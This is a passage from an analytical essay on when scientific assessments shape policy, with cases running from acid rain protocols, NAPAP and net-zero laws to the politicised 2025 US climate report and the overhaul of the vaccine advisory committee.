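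This makes it harder to blame the design of the IPCC for slow progress on climate change. Parson criticised its reports on cutting emissions as broad and vague. Academics and officials wrote them with little help from industry, and governments negotiated the summaries line by line. He proposed separate panels for narrower problems, such as steelmaking or car efficiency. But in 2002 emitting carbon dioxide cost nothing in most industrialised countries, so few companies needed what such a panel could offer. Parson recognised this and hoped that even a small carbon price would interest them.

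The economics of the two problems also differ. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, as Grundmann notes, while transport, housing, farming and nearly every industry use fossil fuels. He concludes that a united scientific voice was neither necessary for the ozone treaty nor sufficient for climate policy. Maxwell and Briscoe add that CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so the cost of replacing them was spread thinly, whereas climate policy imposes concentrated losses on particular industries.

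Agreement on ozone was not easy, as governments had been deadlocked for a decade before the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting approaches*, complained that "revisionists" frustrated with the climate talks were dismissing the protocol as an easy victory. He was defending his own achievement, but the long deadlock supports him. Developing countries also mattered, although Grundmann writes that they played no role. Their use of CFCs was growing quickly, and they joined the phase-out only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for it.

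### Acid rain and the cheapest way to divide the cuts

European governments had a harder bargaining problem with acid rain. Sulphur dioxide can travel hundreds of kilometres before it comes down, so the countries that would pay for cleaner power stations were often not the ones losing fish and trees. In 1985 a group of countries agreed to each cut their sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels, a simple figure with no particular basis in ecology. Britain, whose emissions reached Scandinavia, refused to join.

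Scientists then developed a different starting point, the critical load, which is the largest amount of a pollutant that an ecosystem can receive each year without significant harm, according to present knowledge. A lake on granite has a low critical load because the rock neutralises little acid, while limestone can neutralise much more. National teams mapped these limits across Europe, and negotiators could compare them with the amount of sulphur falling there.

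The RAINS model, built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, connected the maps to national policy. It estimated each country's emissions from its energy use and calculated how much of that pollution the weather carried to each square of a grid covering Europe. It also included each country's costs for reducing emissions. Negotiators could choose a limit on deposition, and the model would find the cheapest set of national cuts that met it in every square.

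The technology of the time could not bring deposition below the critical load everywhere, so the negotiators worked from a target of closing 60% of the gap between existing deposition and the critical load. They set the critical load in each square low enough to protect 95% of its ecosystems.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the model's recommended cuts were unequal. A forest can tolerate 5 kg of sulphur per hectare each year but receives 15 kg. Closing 60% of the 10 kg gap means reducing deposition by 6 kg. Two countries each emit 1 million tonnes. The upwind country's emissions account for 10 kg of the deposition, its neighbour's for 2.5 kg, and sources further away for the rest. Removing a tonne costs €600 in the upwind country and €400 in the neighbour.

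If both countries cut by the same percentage, each has to cut by 48%, at a total cost of €480 million. If the upwind country alone cuts by 60%, the forest gets the same protection for €360 million. The neighbour's cuts are cheaper per tonne, but it has to remove four times as much sulphur to have the same effect on the forest. Under the cheapest plan, the upwind country pays the whole cost. In practice, the cost per tonne rises as a country runs out of easy measures, and RAINS had to meet targets for hundreds of grid squares at once, so its solutions spread the cuts more widely among countries.

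The sulphur protocol that governments signed in Oslo in 1994 gave each country its own target. Germany agreed to cut emissions by 83% from the 1980 level by 2000, and Spain by 35%. Britain joined this time and accepted an 80% cut, about what the 60% target implied for it, but obtained a deadline of 2010 instead of 2000. An annex to the treaty listed critical sulphur deposition for individual grid squares, a clearer sign of an assessment's influence than most legal texts contain.

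The 1985 agreement is also a good comparison because it covered the same pollutant under the same parent treaty. Governments chose a flat percentage cut in 1985, without critical loads, but accepted very different obligations from one another in 1994, when they used them. The model seems to have changed how they divided the effort. It is much less certain that it caused the fall in emissions, because some governments were promising cuts in 1994 that they expected to make anyway. A European directive of 1988 already required Britain to cut sulphur from its existing large power stations and industrial plants by 60%, and Britain's newly privatised electricity companies were replacing coal with gas. In eastern Europe, heavy industry had collapsed along with communism.

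### The 1.5°C report and net-zero laws

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments pledged to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had pressed for the lower limit, which scientists had studied much less. The Paris conference therefore invited the IPCC to report on it in 2018.

The report, published that October, compared the damage at 1.5°C and 2°C of warming and examined how the world could stay at 1.5°C. In scenarios that exceeded 1.5°C briefly or not at all, global carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. Net zero means removing as much carbon dioxide from the atmosphere as is still being emitted. In the scenarios for 2°C, emissions reached net zero around 2070.

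A week later the British government asked its statutory advisers, the Climate Change Committee, whether to strengthen the national target. The target was then an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from the 1990 level by 2050. In May 2019 the committee recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June.

The British government was moving toward a net zero law before the IPCC reported. In March 2016 a minister told Parliament that Britain would need to put the Paris goal of net zero into law, and that the question was "not whether, but how". In April 2018, six months before the IPCC report, the government announced that it would ask the committee for advice once the report was out. The publication date therefore set the timetable, whatever the findings. Sweden's parliament had already adopted a target of net zero by 2045 in 2017.

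The committee's change of mind is better evidence that the content mattered. In October 2016, after considering the Paris Agreement, it advised against a new British target for the time being. By 2019 it had the IPCC's scenarios, which gave it a global date to work from. Its cost estimates had also fallen, and it now expected net zero to cost 1 to 2% of national income in 2050, the range Parliament had accepted in 2008 for the 80% target. But cheaper wind power and batteries might have changed its advice even without a report on 1.5°C.

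Even the 2050 date is ambiguous evidence of the IPCC's influence. The IPCC's date applied to carbon dioxide worldwide, while the British target covers all greenhouse gases in one country and kept the deadline already in the law. Politics had also changed by the spring of 2019, when school strikes and the Extinction Rebellion protests filled the news. Theresa May, who had announced her resignation as prime minister, wanted to leave a legacy. The chancellor, Philip Hammond, warned her that the target could cost more than £1 trillion. He lost the argument, but he never said that the science had convinced him. The report probably had more effect on when Britain legislated and how ambitious the target was than on whether Britain acted.

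New Zealand's law of November 2019 borrowed much more directly from the report. It requires a cut of 24 to 47% in methane from farming and waste by 2050. That range is the middle half of the global results in the IPCC's scenarios for agricultural methane. The IPCC had not proposed it as a target for any single country, let alone one with so many cattle. New Zealand also measured the cut from 2017 instead of 2010. This is instrumental use by any definition, though lawmakers used the range for something the IPCC had not calculated.

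### England's Lawton Review

National reviews can also change policy quickly. In 2010 a panel led by the ecologist John Lawton reported on whether England's nature reserves could cope with climate change and other pressures. It found them too small and isolated, and made 24 recommendations, which it summed up as "more, bigger, better, joined". Less than a year later the government adopted this approach, known as landscape-scale conservation, in its first policy paper on the natural environment in over 20 years.

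In *Honest advocacy for nature*, Rose, Brotherton and colleagues (2016) studied how this happened through documents and interviews with 35 people, including the minister who had received the report. Lawton's panel had asked for 12 "ecological restoration zones", and the government's policy paper promised 12 "nature improvement areas". That match is stronger evidence of influence than the attention both documents gave to climate change, which the review mentioned 76 times and the policy paper 59 times. British politicians had been talking about climate change since long before the review.

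The idea was at least 20 years old. A report with a similar scope had recommended it a decade before Lawton's and seems to have had little direct effect. One of its authors told the researchers that Lawton could say things the earlier authors could not, because evidence that species were moving had accumulated in the meantime. Almost three-quarters of the works that Lawton's panel cited dated from 2000 or later. Several officials praised the writing in Lawton's report, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the writing, because the later report also had better science and was read by a different government.

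The review's political timing was largely luck. A Labour government had commissioned it, and the Conservative-led coalition that received it could easily have ignored it. But the Conservatives had promised the "greenest government ever", and newspapers were attacking ministers over a plan to sell public forests. One official remembered a feeling that "something big and visible needed to be done". The new environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, cared about the subject, and Lawton recalled that her copy of the review was covered in handwritten notes.

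The panel made good use of this. It included representatives of farmers and landowners as well as conservation groups, so no powerful group attacked the result. It presented local projects that already worked, which officials said gave them confidence. It also argued for local decisions just as the government was promoting them. Ministers were cutting public spending and would have struggled to fund the full network, which would cost between £600 million and £1.1 billion, but they could afford the 12 zones at once.

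Most of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the findings. Rose and colleagues quoted mainly those closest to the review and the policy paper, including Lawton, and one of the researchers worked for Natural England, a government agency with a member on the panel. But the match between the two sets of 12 areas does not depend on anyone's memory, so the case that the review influenced the policy paper is still strong. The effect on wildlife is less clear. Some interviewees said the government had carried out the policy poorly, but the researchers left that theme out of their analysis because fewer people raised it and it was not the focus of their study.

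## Why were other assessments ignored?

A competent assessment can fail to influence a decision because it arrives late or addresses the wrong question, because nobody with power asked for it, because its audience cannot act on it, or because it loses political support. The American acid rain programme of the 1980s was late, but its critics and managers still disagree about whether the delay mattered.

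### The US acid rain programme

Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 and gave it ten years to report on the causes and effects of acid rain. Riordan's *Acid Deposition* reports that the program's annual budget grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987. *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019) puts the total cost of the first decade at nearly $600 million.

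By 1981 many scientists accepted that sulphur pollution had helped to acidify several hundred lakes in the north-eastern United States and south-eastern Canada, and a National Academy of Sciences report that year envisaged cutting sulphur emissions by half. But nobody knew how many of the thousands of unstudied lakes were acidic or soon would be. In treaty talks, Canadian scientists proposed limiting the sulphate in rain and snow to 20 kg per hectare a year, because they had found no acidic lakes where less than that fell. American scientists replied that some Scandinavian lakes were acidic at 10 kg, and the talks broke down in 1982.

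President Reagan and members of Congress from coal states wanted more research before any new controls. Riordan, who had worked on the talks for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes this as a conscious decision. The decision was based partly on the assumption that widespread damage was unlikely within five to ten years.

The research did narrow the uncertainty. Reason's *No Pap* (1990), a short article in a libertarian magazine, listed the main findings that June. Pollution from burning fossil fuels had caused most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams. However, only 4% of the sampled lakes were acidic, and scientists had found no evidence that acid rain harmed crops. Environmentalists and coal companies could therefore both quote findings that supported their positions.

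NAPAP neglected to turn these findings into advice. One of its task groups was supposed to compare the costs and effects of different controls, with assessments due in 1985, 1987 and 1989. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) recounts that a new director, J. Laurence Kulp, shifted the programme towards natural science, and that NAPAP disbanded the group. *Acid Rain* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, attributes the first delay to managers underestimating how long it would take to review and approve the document. The first assessment came out in 1987. Critics accused Kulp of slanting its summary, and he resigned. The next two assessments never appeared. A review board later estimated that NAPAP had spent less than 10% of its money on assessment.

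NAPAP's most ambitious tool was a computer model of the atmosphere. Scientists could not assume that halving emissions would halve acid rain, because sulphur dioxide turns into sulphuric acid by reacting with oxidants, which are other chemicals in the air. If there is only enough oxidant to convert half of the gas, removing a tenth of the gas may leave the amount of acid unchanged. The model simulated these reactions, and NAPAP's staff planned to feed its results into models of lakes and forests so they could tell Congress what each possible cut would achieve. But the teams had built models whose inputs and outputs did not match. One headquarters official told Oppenheimer and colleagues that the combined uncertainty would have left "no confidence in anything".

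Meanwhile, Congress was deciding how much to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations, and the main options were 10 or 12 million tons a year. In November 1990 it chose 10 million, roughly half of what coal-burning plants emitted, and allowed power companies to trade emission permits. NAPAP did not publish its final assessment until 1991. In *NAPAP*, Milton Russell, who chaired the programme's review board, judges that it had almost no influence on the law. He partly blames politicians who wanted legislation more than a full explanation of the issues. A former head of one of the agencies involved recalled that the Bush administration was in no hurry to publish the findings because they did not support every part of its plan.

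James Mahoney, who replaced Kulp, told Oppenheimer and colleagues that the late date made no difference. Mahoney had attended White House discussions of the bill and could give officials the results in person. The article in Reason supports this, since anyone could read the main findings there five months before the law passed. But when Mahoney tried to persuade officials to choose 12 million tons by 2002, they preferred 10 million by 2000, which was easier to explain. Another NAPAP official remembered people saying that the number needed two digits to satisfy the Canadians.

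Even if officials knew the results in time, the results didn't help them choose a policy, which was the more serious problem. In *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*, Janetos, who managed research for the EPA, blames the order of the work. Scientists studied the pollution in the order it travelled, from chimney to cloud to lake, so most of the early money went to atmospheric chemistry. Policy staff were asking how many lakes and forests were damaged and whether the damage would get worse. Ecological fieldwork takes longer, and Janetos thinks it should have started at the same time. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, an evaluation from Carnegie Mellon University, identifies gaps in the information on the costs and benefits that mattered most for policy.

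Some of this criticism relies on hindsight. Riordan describes researchers and policy makers choosing questions together in 1983 and 1984, including how many lakes were acidic. Politicians were then arguing about whether to act at all, but by 1989 the White House had decided to act and the argument was about how much to cut emissions. Herrick and Jamieson (1995), in *The Social Construction of Acid-Rain*, feared that analysts were drawing the wrong lessons from NAPAP, and objected that NAPAP's critics assumed policy makers' needs would stay the same for ten years.

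NAPAP's assessment might also have misled Congress if it had arrived on time, because two errors made the law look less worthwhile than it was. In forecasting emissions without a new law, NAPAP assumed that a cleaner type of coal plant would supply 73,000 megawatts by 2010. In 2012 there were two such plants, supplying about 500 megawatts in total. NAPAP also expected the emissions cuts to cost $2.5 to $3.5 billion a year, but later estimates were $1 to $2 billion.

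NAPAP's defenders point to what happened after 1990. *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface* (Peterson and Shriner, 2004) notes that NAPAP's 1980s lake survey became a baseline for measuring whether the law worked. Congress also kept the programme going and asked it to report on the costs, benefits and effectiveness of the new controls, according to NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress*. These facts are good evidence that the money was not wasted, although Janetos complains that nobody repeated the lake survey in a form designed to detect change. They are weaker evidence that the research shaped the law. NAPAP (2010) states that 1980s research by its own scientists and others "culminated in" the acid rain controls, but the academy had envisaged a cut of the same size before most of that research began.

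### Policy windows

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for why governments neglect a problem for years and then suddenly act on it. In his account, officials notice problems, specialists work out solutions and the political mood changes, all largely independently of one another. A policy window is a period when a recognised problem, a workable solution and political will coincide. A disaster, an election or a scheduled event such as the renewal of a law can open one. Windows close quickly, so advocates need a proposal ready before one opens.

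Acid rain fits this account well. In 1982 the problem was familiar and some members of Congress were pushing for controls, but Reagan and the coal states opposed them. In January 1989 George H. W. Bush, who had campaigned as an environmentalist, became president. That month George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the power stations, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Economists and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had also promoted permit trading, which let companies cut emissions wherever it was cheapest. Oppenheimer and colleagues conclude that the Bush administration acted on much the same scientific knowledge that the Reagan administration had a few years earlier.

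This is a weak test, because anyone can identify a window after a law has passed. Both the politics and the proposed solution had changed since 1982, so the comparison can't show whether Bush and Mitchell could have succeeded without permit trading. The three parts were also not independent. Opponents of controls used the continuing research as a reason to wait, so NAPAP may have helped keep the window closed, though Reagan would probably have resisted new rules anyway.

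The idea is more useful for judging which of NAPAP's missed deadlines mattered. Its first director, Chris Bernabo, thought the programme could have kept pace with Congress if the 1985 assessment had come out on time. But Reagan still had more than three years left in office then. NAPAP never produced the assessment due in 1989, which would have come out while the White House and Congress were writing the bill.

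### The Global Biodiversity Assessment

The UN Environment Programme sponsored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a volume of more than 1,000 pages that scientists prepared between 1993 and 1995. They wrote it mainly for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting the world's species and ecosystems and sharing their benefits. Those governments had not asked for the assessment, and they largely ignored it. They first met as a treaty body late in 1994, when the work was well under way.

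One explanation is that the assessment had no mandate from governments. The scientists presented it as independent, and officials saw no reason to treat it as their own. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) instead gives it as an example of work that lacked salience, because the treaty's members had little interest in the questions the scientists had asked. The explanations probably overlap, because governments that commission a report have to say what they want to know. In this case, many developing countries wanted to know who would profit from their plants and animals, and a survey of biodiversity science could not settle that.

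By 2006 scientists were calling for an "IPCC for biodiversity" (Bridgewater, 2020). In 2012 governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), and this time they were involved before the writing began. Member governments submit requests, agree on the scope of each assessment and approve its summary line by line. IPBES finished an assessment of pollinators such as bees in early 2016, and the treaty's members endorsed its main messages that December.

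The founders of IPBES also had the IPCC as a model, so they did not learn all of this from the failure of 1995. A government that asks for an assessment may still do little after reading it. The biodiversity treaty's members set themselves 20 targets for 2020 and fully met none of them.

### Drought forecasts in Zimbabwe

El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, often brings drought to southern Africa. In September 1997, with an unusually strong El Niño developing, forecasters from the region met at Kariba in Zimbabwe to agree on an outlook for the coming rains. The outlook gave the chances that rainfall would be below, near or above normal, but by the time it reached most farmers, it had become a warning of drought. Banks cut their lending to farmers, and then much of Zimbabwe had close to normal rain. Banks could use the forecast by lending less, but it was far less useful to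 farmers, some of whom lost their credit because of it.

An invented example shows why the lost probabilities mattered. A family can plant slow-growing maize, which yields 10 bags in a normal year and 2 in a drought, or fast-growing maize, which yields 7 and 5. If the chance of drought is 45%, the slow maize yields 6.4 bags on average and the fast maize 6.1. A family that hears only that drought is coming will choose the fast maize, and will harvest 3 fewer bags than it could have if the rain is normal. A family that would starve on 2 bags should choose the fast maize anyway, or plant some of each. To choose well, a family needs to know the chance of drought as well as how small a harvest it could survive, and a plain warning of drought doesn't include that chance.

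In 2002 Anthony Patt, who studies how people use climate information, and the Zimbabwean researcher Chiedza Gwata listed six obstacles that stopped farmers from using the forecasts. Farmers doubted the forecasters after 1997, and many trusted local signs such as the fruiting of wild trees. The forecasts covered areas much larger than a village, were hard to understand and came through institutions that did not serve small farmers well. Farmers also lacked choices, since a farmer who believed the forecast still had to find the right seed and pay for it. Cash and colleagues add that farmers need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall.

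Patt, Gwata and Pablo Suarez then held workshops in four villages, where farmers discussed the forecast alongside past rainfall and their own signs of coming rain. The results, published in 2005, showed that farmers who attended were more likely to use the forecasts than those who heard them elsewhere, such as on the radio. Farmers who said they had changed their farming in response had better harvests than usual. Some of the gain may be because the farmers chose whether to use the forecast, and more capable farmers may have been more likely to do so. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that subsistence farmers cannot use probabilities.

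### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to provide "competent, unbiased information" about the effects of technology, according to the agency's internal review (Office of Technology Assessment 1993). Congressional committees requested studies, and a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw the agency. Its staff published about 750 reports. Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 and stopped funding the agency the following year. It closed in September 1995.

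The new leaders, including the House speaker Newt Gingrich, had promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. The agency cost about $22 million a year, so closing it saved little, but it let them say they had abolished an agency. Supporters suspected a grudge, because the agency's reports in the 1980s had cast doubt on Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, and some conservatives had long thought that it favoured Democrats. Critics said that its reports took too long, often more than a year, and that Congress could get similar help elsewhere. The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, disputes the last point on the grounds that Congress's other research agencies evaluated existing programmes or gave quick answers, and did not provide the same technical depth.

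The Office of Technology Assessment's choice of clients probably did it more harm than hostility to its findings. The agency worked mainly for committee leaders, and House Republicans had spent 40 years in the minority without chairing a committee. Many of the members who voted in 1995 were new and had never used its work. Congress was looking for an agency to close because of the promise to cut spending, and this lack of users helps to explain why it chose this one. Hostility alone is not a sufficient explanation, because the agency also had Republican supporters. Senator Ted Stevens wrote a supportive statement for one of its annual reports in the early 1990s, and the Republican congressman Amo Houghton led the campaign to save it. The House voted to keep some of its funding, but the Senate refused.

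### Which failures could better design have prevented?

The biodiversity assessment was probably the easiest to save from being ignored. The UN Environment Programme could have waited a year or two for the treaty's members to meet, and then asked them what they needed. The scientists would then have had readers, though they would have lost some independence and governments might have steered them away from awkward subjects.

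Better design could also have prevented much of the trouble in Zimbabwe. Forecasters could have kept the probabilities and explained them in person, as Patt's team later did, although doing this in every village is expensive. An explanation would not have helped a farmer who had no money for different seed.

For acid rain, Congress could have reserved a larger share of the budget for assessment and required short reports every year or two. NAPAP would then have had current findings to offer whenever the politics changed, as they did in 1989. Timely reports might have improved the law, though they would not have persuaded Reagan, and Bush and Mitchell acted without them. Janetos writes that the policy dealt effectively with sulphur but put off dealing with nitrogen, even though ecologists already knew that nitrogen pollution was harming forests.

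The Office of Technology Assessment already had a board split evenly between the parties and took its questions from Congress. If it had reported faster and done more work for ordinary members of Congress, it would have won more defenders, perhaps enough to survive a close vote. But Congress set its budget every year, and better reports could not have protected it from a majority that had promised cuts.

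## How do assessments become politicised?

An assessment is politicised when its authors, process or findings become objects of political conflict, or when somebody shapes them to fit a political aim. A report can provoke a political fight without being slanted, because opponents often attack sound work. Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment, but a government that still wants experts behind its decisions can instead choose authors whose conclusions it can predict, commission a rival to an assessment it dislikes, or replace the members of a standing committee. People outside government can attack the process behind a report. Experts can also politicise their own work by presenting a policy they favour as a finding.

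In 2025 the Trump administration commissioned a dissenting climate report from five hand-picked authors and dismissed an entire vaccine committee. Both decisions led to lawsuits. Officials had to release internal emails in the climate case, so outsiders can check much of what happened.

### The Climate Working Group

In 2009 the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, and the agency later made similar findings for power stations and for oil and gas facilities. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the finding. That month the Energy Department, without telling the public, set up a Climate Working Group of five researchers known for questioning mainstream climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer.

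Emails quoted in Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) show how closely the Climate Working Group worked to the EPA's timetable. On 19 April 2025 an Energy Department official told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. Five days later an official was waiting for a new "interim/rushed" deadline from the EPA, which had agreed to hold its proposal until it could include the group's work. The Environmental Defense Fund sued for the emails and chose which ones to quote, but the quoted words are the department's.

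The group sent its report to the EPA in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The Energy Department published it in July, alongside the EPA's proposal to repeal the finding. The proposal cited the report 22 times, by the Environmental Defense Fund's count. The order of events suggests symbolic use, since the EPA had reopened the question before the group wrote anything. In April, one member circulated an essay, calling it a "good explanation" of why the administration might prefer to act without a science paper.

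The report argued that other scientists had overstated the dangers of climate change. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, led a group of 85 who judged it "not scientifically credible", and 114 public health researchers filed a similar rebuttal. Some of the objections were about omissions, which can make even an accurate citation misleading. The epidemiologist Kristie Ebi told Inside Climate News (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision to Rescind*) that the report correctly cited her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide. It left out her finding that they also become less nutritious. When experimenters doubled the carbon dioxide, wheat and rice lost about 10% of their protein and 30% of their B vitamins.

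The Energy Department replied that the report was a draft and that the public comment period served as its peer review, according to E&E News' *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*. Curry defended the work in a statement to E&E News (2026) and blamed activist scientists for a "manufactured consensus". The idea behind this defence is reasonable. In 2017 Koonin had proposed a "red team" exercise for climate science, in which critics challenge an assessment and its authors answer in public, and this might expose real errors. But the 2025 group only made the challenge, and the EPA cited its report before anybody had answered.

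The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires groups of outside advisers to meet openly, publish their records and have a balanced membership. The government argued that the five had merely exchanged facts and information, which would have exempted them. It also disbanded the group, and Axios' *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science* (2025) describes how the plaintiffs tried to stop this from ending the case. In September, Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, ruled that the report plainly gave policy advice and that the act therefore applied. The Justice Department later stopped contesting the violation.

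On 30 January 2026 Young declared that the group had violated the act's rules on open meetings, open records and balance, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's timeline of the case. The judgment was narrower than the plaintiffs' press release suggests. Young did not rule on the science, and he had refused to bar the EPA from using the report. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the act, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*.

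Two weeks later the EPA repealed the endangerment finding. In a footnote to the final rule, the agency said that, because of "concerns raised by some commenters", it was not relying on the report for any part of the decision. It argued instead that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to limit vehicle emissions in response to global climate change, and that such limits would be futile because American vehicles emit too little to matter. When Inside Climate News asked about the group, the agency denied having engaged with it, which is hard to reconcile with emails about the EPA's deadlines.

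Dessler thinks the EPA dropped the report because it "couldn't defend it in court". The agency said it had always considered the repeal "legal in nature", but its proposal had also argued that the science was too uncertain. Meghan Greenfield, a former EPA lawyer, explained in E&E News' *Why EPA might purge climate skepticism from its endangerment repeal* that this scientific argument depended on the report, so the agency would have struggled to keep it after dropping the report. If the courts accept the legal argument, no later administration can use the act to limit greenhouse gases, whereas a later EPA could reverse a scientific judgement. The EPA might therefore have preferred the legal argument even if the report had been better.

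The report has continued to cause trouble for the government. In July 2026 a group of states, cities and campaigners asked the appeals court to pause the case over the repeal. Menton (2026), a blogger who supports the repeal, quotes their complaint in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* that the EPA first based its futility argument on the report and then substituted a new analysis that the public had no chance to examine. He calls this a trivial excuse for delay and describes the report's authors as "five of the top people in the field". *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation, reports that in mid-August the court had not yet set a timetable for arguments on whether the repeal was lawful.

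### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines for more than 60 years. Its votes also affect which vaccines insurers must pay for, so control of its membership is valuable. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members.

Kennedy said the changes were necessary to restore confidence in vaccine policy, according to RISE's *Federal judge stops HHS, CDC vaccine policy overhaul*, and he accused the old committee of conflicts of interest. Later that summer, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA that the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy's department also justified the changes by saying that the Biden administration had appointed every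 member and that President Trump would otherwise have had to wait until 2028 to choose a majority. This was true, but members serve overlapping terms partly so that no single administration can pick them all.

Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) notes that the replacements included vocal vaccine sceptics. The new members voted to remove thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, from flu vaccines and to weaken the recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines. In September 2025 they recommended that children under four not get the combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Lee (2025) reports in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know* that they postponed a decision on hepatitis B at the same meeting. They later voted to limit the long-standing recommendation that every newborn receive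 a hepatitis B vaccine.

The biggest change came from a CDC memo rather than a committee vote. In January 2026 the memo cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11, according to CIDRAP's *Federal judge blocks Kennedy’s changes to childhood vaccine policy*. CIDRAP is a research centre at the University of Minnesota that runs its own vaccine review project, so it is partly a competitor of the new committee. Because the department made this change without the committee, it is harder to judge how much Kennedy gained by replacing the members.

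The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the memo, 13 of Kennedy's appointments and every vote the new committee had taken (AAI, *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul*, 2026). The earlier childhood schedule took effect again. Murphy concluded that the plaintiffs could probably show that the department had installed the new members unlawfully, without proper vetting. The ruling was preliminary, with a full hearing still to come.

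The government appealed. In June, Woodward and Zorn (2026) told the appeals court in their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". They had a point about the consequences, since the committee could not advise on new vaccines while its members could not sit. Kennedy had promised to restore confidence, but in November the specialist magazine IDSA Reporter carried advice for doctors to "rely on other sources" when deciding whether to believe the CDC (*ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*, 2026). By then the American Academy of Pediatrics was publishing its own schedule, and groups of states had begun to issue joint recommendations.

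One advantage of changing a committee's members over commissioning a rival report is that the new members inherit the committee's name and legal role. The Climate Working Group had to compete with decades of assessments by better-known bodies, while the votes of Kennedy's appointees counted as official advice for months before a court intervened.

Democrats have replaced advisers too. In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee and the agency's larger Science Advisory Board. Regan argued that the previous administration had distorted both by excluding scientists who held EPA grants. The agency then asked the public for nominations and let the dismissed members apply again. These steps let outsiders compare the people chosen with the people available, though they don't prove that the new members were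 impartial. An incoming government has to be able to appoint advisers at some point, but its choices are more suspicious when it removes everyone at once, picks replacements quickly and favours people who have already said what they would recommend.

### Attacks on the process

Opponents who cannot refute a report's findings can try to show that its authors broke the rules. In November 1995 governments approved an IPCC summary that reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. The following June the physicist Frederick Seitz, who had not attended the meeting, accused the panel in the Wall Street Journal of corrupting peer review, because Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter on the causes of climate change, had altered its text after the governments met. Santer had made the changes to respond to comments from reviewers and governments, as the IPCC's procedures required.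 He still spent months answering the accusation, and most newspaper readers had no way to judge a dispute over drafting rules.

The lawsuit over the Climate Working Group also attacked process, and the plaintiffs also disliked the findings, but unlike Seitz's complaint, theirs was correct. The law required open meetings and a balanced membership, and the group had neither. The breach also affected the report's quality, because a balanced group would probably have included someone who knew what Ebi had found about protein. A complaint about process is most valuable when critics can identify the rule, the breach and the passage that would otherwise have been different. Seitz could point to changed passages but not to a broken rule.

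### When experts become advocates

The International Whaling Commission, a treaty body, voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, partly because nobody knew how many whales were left. Its Scientific Committee then spent years devising a formula for safe catches. The formula allows no hunting of any population below 54% of its original size and sets lower catches where counts are uncertain. The committee judged that whalers could safely take a limited number of minke whales, which are small and comparatively numerous.

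Scientists on the committee then said that minke whales should therefore be hunted. The population estimates support that conclusion only if people may hunt any animal they can hunt sustainably, and several governments rejected that premise. Australia, for example, opposed killing whales however many there were. The scientists had no more authority than anybody else on whether hunting whales was acceptable, and by treating their view as part of their findings, they gave opponents of whaling a reason to distrust the estimates as well.

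The scientists had a grievance, though. Governments had justified the suspension by citing uncertainty, and many kept it when the uncertainty shrank. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt the formula, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest at how the commission had treated unanimous scientific advice. The commission accepted the formula a year later but has never used it to set a commercial catch. Some of the governments that had asked for better science seem to have opposed whaling for other reasons all along.

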